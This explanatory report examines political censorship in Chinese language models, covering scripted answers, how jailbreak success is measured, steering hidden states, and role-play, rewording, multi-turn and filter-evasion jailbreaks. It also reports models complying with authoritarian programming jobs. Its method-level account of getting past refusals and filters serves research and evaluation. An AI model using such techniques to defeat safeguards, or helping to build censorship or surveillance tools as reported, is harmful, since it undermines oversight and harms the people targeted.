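Chinese developers have reason to prefer scripted answers to refusals, because the security standard limits refusals and customers dislike them. The evidence that models have shifted from refusals to scripted answers is strongest for Alibaba's, while DeepSeek seems to have mainly replaced real answers with scripted ones.

In mid-2025, China Media Project used data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai to describe how DeepSeek's answers to sensitive questions about China had changed. SpeechMap put 50 such questions to successive models and had another AI model label each reply as complete, evasive or a refusal. In Chinese, V3 (December 2024) gave complete answers to 52% of the questions, the original R1 (January 2025) to 30%, and the R1-0528 update (May 2025) to 2%, or one question. Nearly all of R1-0528's other replies were evasive,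 often in the style of a Party spokesperson.

In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than its predecessor, though it still repeated China's claim to Arunachal Pradesh, a state that India governs. The Chinese training also affected answers about other countries. When China Media Project asked in English about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, the model gave details, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that China doesn't comment on US internal affairs.

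Two 2026 studies of Alibaba's Qwen models found that refusals fell as official answers increased. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) tested three generations of small Qwen models with 32 sensitive questions about China. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, and the answers' scores rose to the maximum on a five-point scale of how closely they followed the Chinese Communist Party's account. An AI model assigned the scores, and on a related task AI judges found political evasion two to three times as often as a human did. The drop in refusals is therefore more certain than the size of the increase in official answers.

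In the other study, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 21,708 responses from nine models that interpret images, seven of them Chinese. Most tasks involved describing a politically sensitive image, and some were text-only questions about its subject. Across four generations of Qwen, refusals fell and answers that promoted the official account became more common. Two AI judges labelled every response, and their labels matched the majority view of human experts 89% of the time on a sample of 200. The Qwen models also differed in size and design, so changes in political training may not explain the whole trend.

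In the study by Yang and colleagues, asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds that a model would give an official account, including for the two non-Chinese models. Some of the slant in Chinese-language answers therefore probably comes from the training text rather than deliberate political training. The Chinese models still gave official accounts 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the non-Chinese models, depending on the judge.

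Other tests from 2026 show that refusal counts miss a lot, though they don't follow models over time:

- *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that four Chinese models deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. They referred users to official channels, for example, or gave so many qualifications that they provided little help.
- The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), only 17% to 41% of the answers were balanced. The rest repeated official doctrine, deflected or refused.
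- CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia, asked about politics in other countries. On sensitive subjects, Kimi switched to the Chinese government's messages in about one answer in three, and DeepSeek in about one in four.

Some Chinese models openly criticise the government. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights. The model answered "Yes" and added that the United Nations, journalists and researchers had documented the violations extensively. Ozerov also screened 46 models and found that only a few Chinese ones treated questions about China differently from matching questions about Western countries.

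Chatbots from different companies also respond differently at any given time. In tests by Reporters Without Borders on about 30 topics, DeepSeek refused most often, while Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen gave longer and sometimes misleading answers. Qwen dismissed reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation". The organisation got almost the same results in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin, whereas most of the other studies found differences between languages. It tested the chatbots with their filters on, and the filters may have hidden such differences in the models themselves.

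### Why scripted answers are hard to notice and to count

When a chatbot refuses to answer, users know it is withholding something and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but a scripted answer gives them no such warning. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that describes the Tank Man photograph as a military parade. Users who ask because they don't recognise the picture most need a correct answer, but they probably won't spot the error, so they are less likely to try a jailbreak than users who already know the picture and will notice the mistake.

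Scripted answers also make it harder to measure jailbreaks. A program can find most refusals by searching for apologies, but *Refusal Steering* (2025) shows that this method misses replies that change the subject, omit facts or repeat government positions. To catch those, a researcher has to compare each reply with a reliable account and decide how much of the truth it must include. People disagree about that, and AI judges can wrongly label replies as propaganda.

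The conditional attack success rate can be especially misleading because it counts only questions that the model refused when asked without a jailbreak. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 questions, gives scripted answers to 60 and gives real answers to 30. A jailbreak that gets real answers to the 10 refused questions but doesn't change the scripted ones has a conditional success rate of 100%, even though the model still withholds 60 of the original 70 answers. A fairer measure would include every question that didn't originally get a real answer, and would count a jailbreak as successful only if the new answer contained the missing information.

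A program that looks only for apologies can also make the opposite error. If a jailbreak turns a refusal into a scripted answer, the program will record a success even though the user has learned only the official position.

### What happens inside the model

Researchers can study how a model withholds an answer by examining its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent the text so far at each layer, or processing step. Frank compared nine open-weight models' hidden states for 24 sensitive questions about China with those for 24 similar questions on other subjects. For each model, he trained a probe, similar to the one in Anthropic's filter, to tell the two groups apart.

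The probes separated the groups perfectly, but this means very little because, with only 48 questions and thousands of numbers for each, a probe can also separate questions sorted at random. Frank therefore trained probes on five political topics and tested them on a sixth. At the best layer, they were right 94% to 100% of the time in the eight models he reports, including 99% for Phi-4-mini, an American model from Microsoft. The models evidently have a general representation of politically sensitive questions about China, and a model can have it without censoring anything. Separate training determines what a model does after recognising such a question.

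To test this, Frank calculated the average difference between the two groups of hidden states, which gives a "political direction", and changed the hidden states along it while the model was answering:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

Here *h* is the original hidden state, *v* is the political direction scaled to length 1, and *α* sets the strength of the change. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), a strength of 1 gives (0, 4), which removes the political part and leaves the rest unchanged. A strength of 8 gives (−21, 4), which pushes the state far in the opposite political direction.

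In Qwen3-8B, most refusals remained when the change was applied at a strength of 2, and none remained at 8. At 20, the text became less coherent. The change that stopped the refusals therefore reversed the political signal, although Frank describes it as removing the signal. Changing unrelated directions, such as formality, did not have the same effect, so an arbitrary change to the model was not enough.

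Frank tried the method on four models, and three then gave accurate answers. The fourth described the wrong historical events in 72% of its answers, which suggests that its factual knowledge and censorship were harder to separate. One of the four, Phi-4-mini, presumably had little Chinese censorship to remove, so the evidence comes mainly from the other three.

Other research has found similar structures in Qwen models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified patterns of activity in Qwen3-8B that corresponded to particular pro-China narratives and were absent from the comparison model. When the researchers strengthened these patterns, the model answered "What's on your mind?" with political statements. *Refusal Steering* reports that adjusting the much larger Qwen3-Next led it to answer a question it had refused, about young Chinese people's opinions of their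 political system. The answer was balanced and not simply anti-Chinese, which is further evidence that the model already had the knowledge.

These methods require access to the model's internal numbers, so someone using a hosted chatbot can't apply them. But they help explain why changing the form of a request can get around a refusal. A model may recognise a forbidden subject in almost any form but have learned to withhold answers only in some of them. Yang and colleagues found that models still gave official accounts of famous political images when shown only a silhouette, so the trained response can persist even when the subject is heavily obscured. But when Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate articles on forbidden subjects, they saw no sign of censorship. Its training seems to have tied the scripted answers to direct questions.

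The link also differs between companies. In models from three developers, Frank found that the political direction was almost unrelated to the direction for refusing harmful requests, such as help with violence. In a fourth developer's model, the two were nearly the same in the early layers. A jailbreak that gets past refusals about weapons may therefore fail on political questions, or the reverse. Success rates in one area are only a rough guide to the other.

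## Role-play, rewording and gradual conversations

If a model is trained to refuse certain kinds of request, a user may get around the refusal by asking in another form. Role-play and rewording change the apparent purpose of a request, for example by asking for a character's speech, a translation or a research summary. A gradual conversation spreads the request over several harmless-looking messages. Encoding hides the words of a request without changing its purpose, so it affects the filters and the model differently.

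### What each method does to filters and training

Role-play is a poor way to get past a keyword filter, because a character who talks about Tiananmen Square still has to name it, and the filter can match the name in the question or the answer. A classifier filter may give a role-play question a lower score if it was trained mainly on direct questions, but a company can add role-play to the training examples, as Anthropic did with known jailbreaks. Role-play works mainly against the model's trained-in refusals. Companies train chatbots to refuse some requests, but also to follow instructions, including requests for fiction about people with all sorts of opinions. A role-play request resembles both kinds of training example, and the reply depends on which kind it resembles more.

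Rewording can affect every layer. A euphemism keeps listed words out of the question. Neutral or academic phrasing can lower a classifier's score and make the request look like one the model learned to answer. Similarly, DeepSeek's R1 would summarise articles on subjects it wouldn't discuss when asked directly. An output filter can still block the answer if it contains listed words. Rewording can also leave the user with less information, because a question vague enough to pass may get an equally vague answer.

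In a gradual conversation, no single question has to contain a forbidden combination of words, so a classifier that scores one message at a time has little evidence to detect the attempt. The model processes the whole conversation before each reply, including its own earlier answers, and language models tend to continue in a similar way. A mildly critical answer therefore makes a more critical one more likely next time. The output filter still checks each answer, and franker answers are more likely to contain something on its list.

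### An automated search for wording that works

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, by Liu, Yu, Wu and Shi, tests how well political refusals withstand these disguises in four American models, four Chinese ones and two small open-weight models. For this test, the researchers wrote 144 requests for help with authoritarian politics, such as rigging elections, censoring the press and building a cult of personality. They put the requests to the models in English, Chinese and French, always in a new conversation. When a model refused, a program disguised the request and tried again, up to 64 times.

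The program had a library of ways to change a request without changing what it asked for. Some gave the request a new setting, assigned the model a role or asked for the content indirectly. Others switched languages or lightly respelled words, so the results don't fully isolate the effects of role-play and rewording. After each attempt, an AI judge scored the reply from 1 to 10 for how fully it satisfied the original request, and only a 10 counted as a success. The program built on the changes that raised the score and dropped the rest.

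The search eventually got the Chinese models to fulfil 74.5% of the English requests they had first refused. This conditional attack success rate was 65.9% in Chinese and 60.2% in French. For the American models, it was 40.7% in English, 52.1% in Chinese and 48.0% in French.

The table shows each model's rates. The first column of figures comes from a separate set of 58 plain requests in English and gives the share that each model openly refused.

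| Model | Plain requests refused | Refused requests later fulfilled, English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 8.3% | 31.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.7% | 15.6% | 38.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7% | 63.6% | 60.4% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 81.4% | 91.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 87.9% | 67.6% | 38.5% | 50.7% |
| Doubao | 96.6% | 69.4% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
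| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4% | 73.6% | 84.4% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek | 79.3% | 87.5% | 57.6% | 26.6% |

Liu and colleagues found almost no relationship between how often a model refused and how well its refusals held up under attack. Claude and Qwen3.8 Max refused the same share of the 58 plain requests, but the search used in the attack test overcame 8.3% of Claude's English refusals and 67.6% of Qwen's.

Claude's result is good evidence that a trained refusal can be strong. The researchers also describe Gemini as strict and robust, but its case is less clear. They judged strictness on the attack test by how many plain requests went unfulfilled, whereas Gemini openly refused only one in five of the 58 requests in the table. A model that refuses only the most extreme requests can have a low conditional rate because those requests are the hardest to disguise. The same effect may explain why DeepSeek's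 rate was so much lower in French than in English, if it refused fewer requests in French to begin with. Gemini's programming interface also has its own safety filters, which may have stopped some attempts.

### What the 74.5% leaves open

The attack test uses requests for help with authoritarian acts, such as rigging an election, which American companies also train their models to refuse. Chinese content rules mainly target questions about other subjects, such as the censored history of 1989. Frank's measurements suggest that success against one kind of refusal only roughly predicts success against the other. Because the test starts from refusals, it also can't show how often rewording replaces a scripted answer with a real one.

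Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by a company's content review as refusals. An attempt that succeeded after such a block may have got past a filter rather than the model's training, perhaps because the new wording left out a listed word. The 74.5% therefore reflects both filters and training, and Liu and colleagues don't report the share of each.

The researchers call the attack results preliminary. An AI judge decided which attempts had succeeded, and because the search stopped at the first success, one mistaken score could make a failed request count as a success. If the judge wrongly gave a 10 to one failed reply in 100, a request that failed all 64 times would have a 47% chance of counting as a success (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). The low success rate of attacks on Claude in English suggests that such mistakes were much rarer, at least for clear refusals. Deflections and half-answers are harder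 to judge, and the Chinese models gave more of them in Chinese.

A person who rephrases once or twice will succeed far less often than the program did. With 64 independent attempts, a success rate of only 2.1% per attempt would produce an overall rate of about 74%. The program's attempts were not independent, because it learned from each reply, and some refusals probably failed almost immediately. Still, the 74% figure applies to determined users with time or software, and a more persistent user could do better, since the program stopped after 64 attempts.

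### When the disguise is routine work

Claude's refusals were less reliable against a different kind of disguise. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Stanford University political scientist Hall tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of historical authoritarian governments. Hall presented the requests at six levels of difficulty, from open requests to ones hidden in documents or computer code. AI judges scored each reply from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as resistance.

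Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%. Euphemisms made all the models somewhat more compliant. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote guidelines that gave less weight to sources critical of its maker, OpenAI, though it warned that this might be viewpoint discrimination.

Compliance rose most when the request was a small programming job in a project with an obviously authoritarian purpose, with nearly every model complying nearly every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for, and Claude added a feature to software that gave a company's critics worse answers. In one of the rare refusals, Claude declined to improve code for identifying and targeting dissidents.

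These jobs didn't hide the project's purpose, so the models didn't need to decode anything. They had apparently learned to refuse requests that sound political, and a request to fix a bug sounds technical. A request for a censored historical account is harder to disguise as technical work, because the user wants the political text itself. But a model might well translate, reformat or correct a political document that it would refuse to write.

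According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic has since used Hall's test to train and evaluate Claude Opus 4.8. Training on such scenarios can improve a model's resistance, but later scores on the same test then become a weaker guide to how Claude would handle unfamiliar disguises. For this reason, Hall has argued for keeping new scenarios secret.

### The same request in China, abroad and in an invented town

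Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment without jailbreaks, which is more reliable than their attack test and closer to what Chinese censors care about. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity on 18 policies. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of two cities and of the government, making 216 in total. The minimum-wage requests, for instance, were set in Guangzhou and Wuhan, Lyon and Marseille, or the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale.

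In English, the four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in fictional places. Kimi provided a detailed plan when a user wanted to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but recommended official channels when the user named Chinese cities. DeepSeek had the largest gap, refusing 90.3% of the requests set in China and 11.1% of those set abroad. Doubao had the smallest, at 98.6% and 61.1%.

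These gaps reflect how the models, or the filters around them, respond to the place named, not general caution, because everything else in the request stayed the same. The effect was weaker in Chinese, where naming China raised open refusals by about 18 percentage points, compared with 62 in English. Counting the half-answers and deflections that were common in Chinese increases the Chinese gap to 32 points.

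The American models also treated China differently, refusing 22.9% of the requests set there and almost none of the others. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), a separate study of requests for politically critical material such as flyers and poems, found that models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about permissive ones. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that products built on these models could spread such restrictions unintentionally. Users anywhere may therefore find it harder to get help criticising governments that restrict speech.

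These results suggest that moving a request into fiction can disguise it effectively, at least when the user wants practical help. Advice on running a petition in an invented town is nearly as useful in a real one. If the user wants facts, a model can easily make up a crackdown in an imaginary country, but the user learns nothing from it about 1989. To get real information, the user has to include enough clues for the model to connect the story with the real event, and those clues may also bring back the refusal or the scripted answer. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, since their fictional versions only used invented names, without a story or characters.

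Presenting a request as fiction also doesn't always get past a model's refusals. *Adding Texture to the Dictatorship Eval*, a follow-up to Hall's test, put the same authoritarian requests into two fictional frames. Every leading model complied when the piece was supposed to expose wrongdoing, but the models refused when a villain was boasting about it. The apparent purpose of the writing seems to have made the difference.

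The kind of help requested affected refusals almost as much as the place. In English, the Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise other people and 32.6% of requests to research or write something alone. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people even when the aim was to support the government. Scholars have found a similar pattern in Chinese social media censorship, which tolerates some criticism but suppresses calls for collective action. The models were less tolerant of criticism, refusing 42% of requests for help with critical writing that involved no organising.

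To test whether the models could tell these requests apart, the researchers asked them, in Chinese, to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi never refused this task, and they correctly labelled 95.2% of the critical writing requests as involving no mobilisation. Doubao refused to classify 61 of the 72 items about organising in China, but only one of the other 360 political items. For three of the four companies, asking for an analysis of the forbidden text was therefore enough to avoid a refusal. Doubao's developer had blocked this workaround for the most sensitive subject, whether through training or a filter.

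### A model trained specifically to comply

In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which they made by retraining DeepSeek's open-weight R1, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. According to Reuters, Huawei said the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" at withholding common kinds of harmful content, including politically sensitive material. Its success rate fell to 40% when testers disguised the requests with role-play, invented scenarios or encoding.

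Huawei also gave an overall score of 83%, which it said was 8% to 15% better than the original R1 and a large Qwen model. The score is a poor measure of robustness because it depends on how many of the test questions were disguised. If it is a simple average over all questions, and the model withheld everything in reply to the plain ones, then about 72% of the questions were plain. A test with equal numbers of plain and disguised questions would have given 70%.

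*DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, the project page from the model's developers, Zhejiang University and Huawei, describes the training but gives no test results. The team wrote examples in Chinese and English based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". Each example pairs a safe reply with reasoning about why the request is or isn't acceptable. The team first trained the model to imitate these examples and then rewarded it for safe behaviour. Most of the disguised requests still succeeded, though one might expect a model that has learned to reason about requests to recognise a disguise more often than one that has only memorised refusals.

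According to Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, Huawei's figures cover 14 categories of threat. The company did not publish a separate figure for politics, so the model may have done better or worse on political requests than on insults or crime. The figures also combine encoding with role-play, so they don't show which was more effective. Huawei has an incentive to present its model favourably, which makes the 40% more credible than the nearly 100%.

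A model with this profile could pass the refusal test in the Chinese security standard, because the test need not include disguised questions. A company could do better by adding more disguised requests to its training data, starting with those that users have already published. Not every company does this thoroughly. In *Security Stress Test*, the research group FAR.AI found that a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, V4-Pro. That test was not about political censorship, but it suggests that a publicly known disguise can still work on a company's next model.

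### Gradual conversations

The main studies of political censorship tested single messages, so there are no good measurements of how often users obtain censored political content through gradual conversations. Naseh and colleagues used single-sentence questions, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* sent DeepSeek the same short request for each of its 646 topics. Ablove and colleagues opened a new chat for every question, as did Liu and colleagues, whose search program started over for each of its 64 attempts.

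The best-known political example is a manual test by a researcher at the Internet Governance Project, a policy group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. On January 25, 2025, the researcher talked to DeepSeek's R1 in Korean. The researcher asked directly whether Xi Jinping was an authoritarian dictator, and R1 acknowledged some authoritarian policies but added that the Chinese people supported him. The researcher then asked about Hong Kong, Taiwan and the Communist Party's problems, and gradually moved to more sensitive subjects. By the end, R1 had described forced labour and mass surveillance in Xinjiang and listed actions by Xi that are "often viewed as 'dictatorial'".

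The test shows that R1 could give such answers, but not that the gradual approach produced them. The researcher never asked about Xinjiang in a new chat, so R1 might have given the same answer immediately. The earlier question about Xi asked whether he was a dictator, while the last one assumed that he behaved like one. That change of wording alone could explain the franker reply. Korean also helped, since Naseh and colleagues found that R1 censored fewer questions in Korean than in Chinese. A keyword filter built for Chinese and English may also miss Korean words.

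The researcher thought that R1 was learning and adapting during the conversation. A chat doesn't change a model's parameters, but earlier messages influence each new answer because they are part of the model's input. This influence doesn't carry over to a new chat.

In the March 2026 test, Hall also used conversations of several messages to request help with authoritarian projects. Claude and ChatGPT resisted all of these requests. Grok resisted far fewer than when asked directly, and DeepSeek complied with all of them. DeepSeek had already complied with most of the direct requests, so its compliance could rise only a little.

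By July 2026, the test covered 20 models and included a series of programming requests that gradually became more authoritarian. *The Alignment Tax*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, reports scores from the public leaderboard: Claude Fable 5 resisted in 22 of 24 cases, GLM 5.2 in one of 21 and DeepSeek V3.2 in none of 21. Results for Chinese companies' models differed widely, though. Across all levels on the leaderboard, Moonshot's Kimi K3 resisted 90.3% of the scenarios, nearly as many as Claude Fable 5, while DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted 11.7%.

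Tests on other subjects give different results for how much a gradual conversation raises the success rate of jailbreaks. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested the same requests in a single message and spread over several. The single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%, but models differed widely. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful jailbreaks worked only as a conversation, so testing only single messages would have missed them. Another 8.3% worked only as a single message. For GPT-3.5, every jailbreak that worked as a conversation also worked as a single message.

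*The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2026) found a bigger advantage for conversations. Across six GPT and Gemini models, two gradual methods, Echo Chamber and Crescendo, succeeded about 50% and 29% of the time on average, compared with 11% for DAN, a role-play prompt. A newer role-play prompt would probably have done better, because DAN had been famous for years and companies had had time to train their models against it. With only 12 tasks, a single success changed a model's rate by eight or nine percentage points. Echo Chamber worked on GPT-5 mini, the most resistant model, 18.2% of the time, Crescendo 16.7% and DAN never.

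*SafeDialBench* (2025) is the broadest test of Chinese models and Chinese-language conversations, with 4,053 dialogues of three to ten turns in Chinese and English. Of the 19 models tested, Baichuan2-7B-Chat had the highest attack success rate, at 69.6%. But two other Chinese models, Yi-34B-Chat and Moonshot-v1, were among the three the researchers rated safest. The dialogues cover safety in general, so the ranking may not hold for political censorship.

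Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran controlled tests of gradual jailbreaks and found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker had planned the sequence than on the length of the conversation or the number of messages. An ordinary user who chats about Chinese history for an hour is therefore less likely to get past a model's refusals by accident than these success rates might suggest.

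Some companies now routinely test for gradual escalation. Anthropic has a simulated user try to steer Claude towards harmful content over a conversation, and Claude Opus 4.8 did better on this test than Opus 4.7, according to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*. The Chinese security standard has no comparable requirement.

### Checking the whole conversation

Li and colleagues argue that a filter can detect a gradual jailbreak only if it has access to enough of the conversation. A filter that checks one message at a time can't detect a purpose that emerges over ten messages, however well the company has trained it. A conversation-level filter checks everything the user and the model have written so far, so it may detect that a series of innocent questions is leading towards a forbidden answer and block the next reply.

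Rechecking the whole conversation after every exchange takes more computation. In a conversation with 20 exchanges of 500 tokens each, a filter that checks each exchange once processes 10,000 tokens, while one that rechecks the whole conversation each time processes 105,000. A company can reduce the computation by storing the filter's intermediate results, or by running the full check only when a simpler one finds something suspicious. DeepSeek's keyword check is a simple first step of this kind, but a conversation made up of harmless-looking questions might never trigger it.

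Conversation-level checks can also over-block. A student who has spent an hour asking about modern Chinese history will have mentioned many sensitive subjects, all of them perhaps permitted. A filter that adds up these mentions may block a final question it would have allowed in a new chat, but ignoring them would remove the information it needs to catch gradual jailbreaks.

A simpler measure is to make the user start a new chat when a filter finds something forbidden, as Yu reported of Chinese chatbots in 2024. The model then loses the earlier conversation, including its own concessions, and the user has to build it up again. This works even if the filter checks each message separately, as long as at least one message or answer triggers it. An ordinary user who mentioned a listed name in passing can lose an hour's work for no good reason. A determined user who kept a copy of the conversation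 can try again and avoid the message that triggered the filter.

Users can also divide a request among several chats and put the pieces together themselves. No single conversation contains the whole request, so to detect it the company would have to link chats within an account, or even across accounts. The security standard lets a service suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material, which requires some record of each account's activity. But that record helps only if the service recognises individual messages as forbidden, and each piece of a divided request may be a permitted question. It is unknown whether any Chinese chatbot checks whole conversations or links separate ones, because the researchers who measured their filters always started from an empty chat.

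## What happens when the model leaves the company's service

A company can check whole conversations or suspend an account only while people use its own servers. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' parameters, which people can run elsewhere. A copy run elsewhere doesn't have the company's filters, but it still has the trained refusals and scripted answers because they are part of the parameters.

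| | Company's own service | Another company's server | User's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's input, search and output filters | active | absent, though the host may add its own | absent |
| Trained refusals and scripted answers | present | present unless the host retrains the model | present unless the user changes the model |
| How a new restriction takes effect | the developer applies it to everyone | the host has to install a new version | the user has to download a new version |

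Running a large model at home is difficult. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 1,340 gigabytes at two bytes each. Most people who want to use it outside DeepSeek's service therefore need another company's servers or must use a much smaller model instead.

### The same model on different computers

On DeepSeek's own service, an output filter may delete a frank answer after R1 writes it. The filter doesn't apply when R1 runs on other computers, but Naseh and colleagues found that R1 often gives the official account even without DeepSeek's filters.

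The same thing happened on the servers of an American company. On January 30, 2025, the chip designer Nvidia began offering R1 to businesses through its own software, at $4,500 per graphics processor per year. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) reports that a test of the trial version found no sign that Nvidia had retrained the model. The model called Taiwan's "reunification" with China a trend that "no force can prevent". Nvidia's product information calls trustworthy AI a "shared responsibility", which leaves any changes to the developers who build on the model.

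Alibaba's QwQ-32B rarely refused Naseh and colleagues' questions when they ran it on their own machines, but it was far stricter on Alibaba's website. Alibaba evidently relied mainly on filters or other controls outside the model, while DeepSeek had trained much of the censorship into R1. Downloading QwQ-32B therefore lets a user escape most of the censorship, while downloading R1 removes only part of it.

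Users who run a model themselves control all the text it reads, including the formatting that normally makes it reply as a chatbot. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tested two ways of using this control on three Chinese models, R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5. The first had the model continue a plain document instead of answering in a chat, and the second put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the sensitive one. Without these methods, all three models scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty, a measure of how accurate and complete their answers were. Both methods raised the scores considerably and reduced refusals and false statements.

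In related tests on smaller models, earlier exchanges on random subjects also helped bypass the censorship. The researchers suggest that models may partly lose their censorship training in longer conversations. That would help explain why gradually steering a chat towards a censored subject might work, although here the researchers supplied the earlier exchanges instead of holding a live chat.

### What smaller models inherit

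Developers often make a small model more capable by training it on a larger model's answers, a process called distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six smaller models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions, all of which R1 had censored, to these smaller models, and each censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of its replies.

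Most of the few remaining cases looked different from R1's. The small models wrote some reasoning, not always coherent, and then refused or gave an official-sounding answer. Many of these questions were about Tiananmen Square, so a few censored examples may have slipped into the training data.

Distillation can still pass on censorship effectively. In the same researchers' Taiwan experiment, just 30 scripted answers brought a small model's censorship rate on that subject to 95.5%. The difference is most likely due to DeepSeek's 800,000 examples containing very few censored answers. A model distilled from examples that are nearly all about mathematics, code and other neutral subjects has little opportunity to learn the larger model's political restrictions.

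Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found more censorship in the largest distilled model. They asked the model which subjects were forbidden, then had it write six requests about each one. They counted a subject as forbidden if the model refused at least half of the attempts. It refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, censorship and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Llama 3.3, the American model that DeepSeek retrained to make the distilled model, refused none of these subjects.

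This is hard to reconcile with a rate of 0.15%. The method searches for refusals, so it can find forbidden subjects that a fixed set of questions would miss, but it doesn't measure how often the model refuses overall. But Naseh and colleagues' questions covered many of the same subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* left this model out of its main tests because the model stated far fewer falsehoods than R1, which supports the view that the restrictions are weaker after distillation. The model probably kept some restrictions, but far fewer than the original.

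Official answers can also reach models that other companies release under their own names. In January 2025, the Californian company Bespoke Labs released Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which it had trained using R1. China Media Project ran the model on its own computer and asked about Taiwan in English and Chinese. In both languages, the model recommended an open mind and respect for other views, then immediately stated that Taiwan is part of China. The test doesn't show whether this claim came from R1's answers or from the model that Bespoke retrained.

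Official answers may also spread to other companies' models through training data. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained a model partly on data generated by Chinese developers' models. Nvidia had tested the model for unwanted bias only in English, so those tests couldn't detect official answers that appear only in Chinese.

### Perplexity's attempt to remove the censorship

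In February 2025, Perplexity, an AI search company in San Francisco, released a retrained version of R1 called R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and built a system to recognise questions about them in several languages. Perplexity used this system to collect 40,000 questions from users, then retrained R1 on factual answers.

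According to Perplexity's download page for *R1 1776*, people and AI judges checked the retrained model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, and it did as well as R1 in mathematics and reasoning. Outside tests confirmed that the retraining had a large effect but found three problems.

Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 questions to R1 1776, and it neither refused nor gave a scripted answer to any of them. They then compared 600 of its answers with those that the original R1 gave after a jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 rated the original model's answer more accurate in 58% and 62.5% of the pairs, respectively. For example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto that he signed but did not write.

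These are AI judges' preferences between two answers, so they don't measure how many answers were wrong. They suggest that the retraining sometimes taught the model to write a confident critical answer even when it lacked the facts. A user who switches to R1 1776 to avoid propaganda may get an invented account of a real dissident's life.

The effect also varied with language. In early March 2025, China Media Project found that the free version of R1 1776 gave more nuanced answers on most sensitive subjects in English, but that its Chinese answers had hardly changed. They still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China "since ancient times" and praised the government's record in Xinjiang.

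The third problem was compression. To save memory, companies often store each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which rounds it to a less precise value. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 in both forms. The 8-bit model refused requests in ten groups of politically sensitive subjects, in both English and Chinese, while the 16-bit model refused none. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit model skipped its reasoning and gave R1's usual refusal.

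The rounding probably erased part of the retraining, though Rager and colleagues did not test whether this was the cause. Suppose Perplexity's training raised a parameter from 0.412 to 0.414. Rounding to two decimal places turns both values into 0.41, so the change disappears. Real 8-bit formats use a different scale, but they can also lose small changes this way.

Perplexity made this mistake in its own product. One of its engineers confirmed to the researchers that the company had evaluated the 16-bit model but was serving customers the 8-bit one. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025. China Media Project ran its test before that date, so it may have used a compressed model, though this would not explain why the English answers were better. People who download models face the same risk because they often choose compressed copies to save memory. R1 1776's page lists 12 such copies made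 by others, and a test of the original doesn't guarantee that they all behave the same way.

### Later methods and their side effects

Researchers have since developed methods that don't require thousands of answers about Chinese politics. *Refusal Steering*, by the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, changes the model's hidden states while it answers, without changing its parameters. The researchers tested it on 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics and 100 harmful requests on other subjects, such as fraud. An AI judge also counted propaganda and deflections as refusals.

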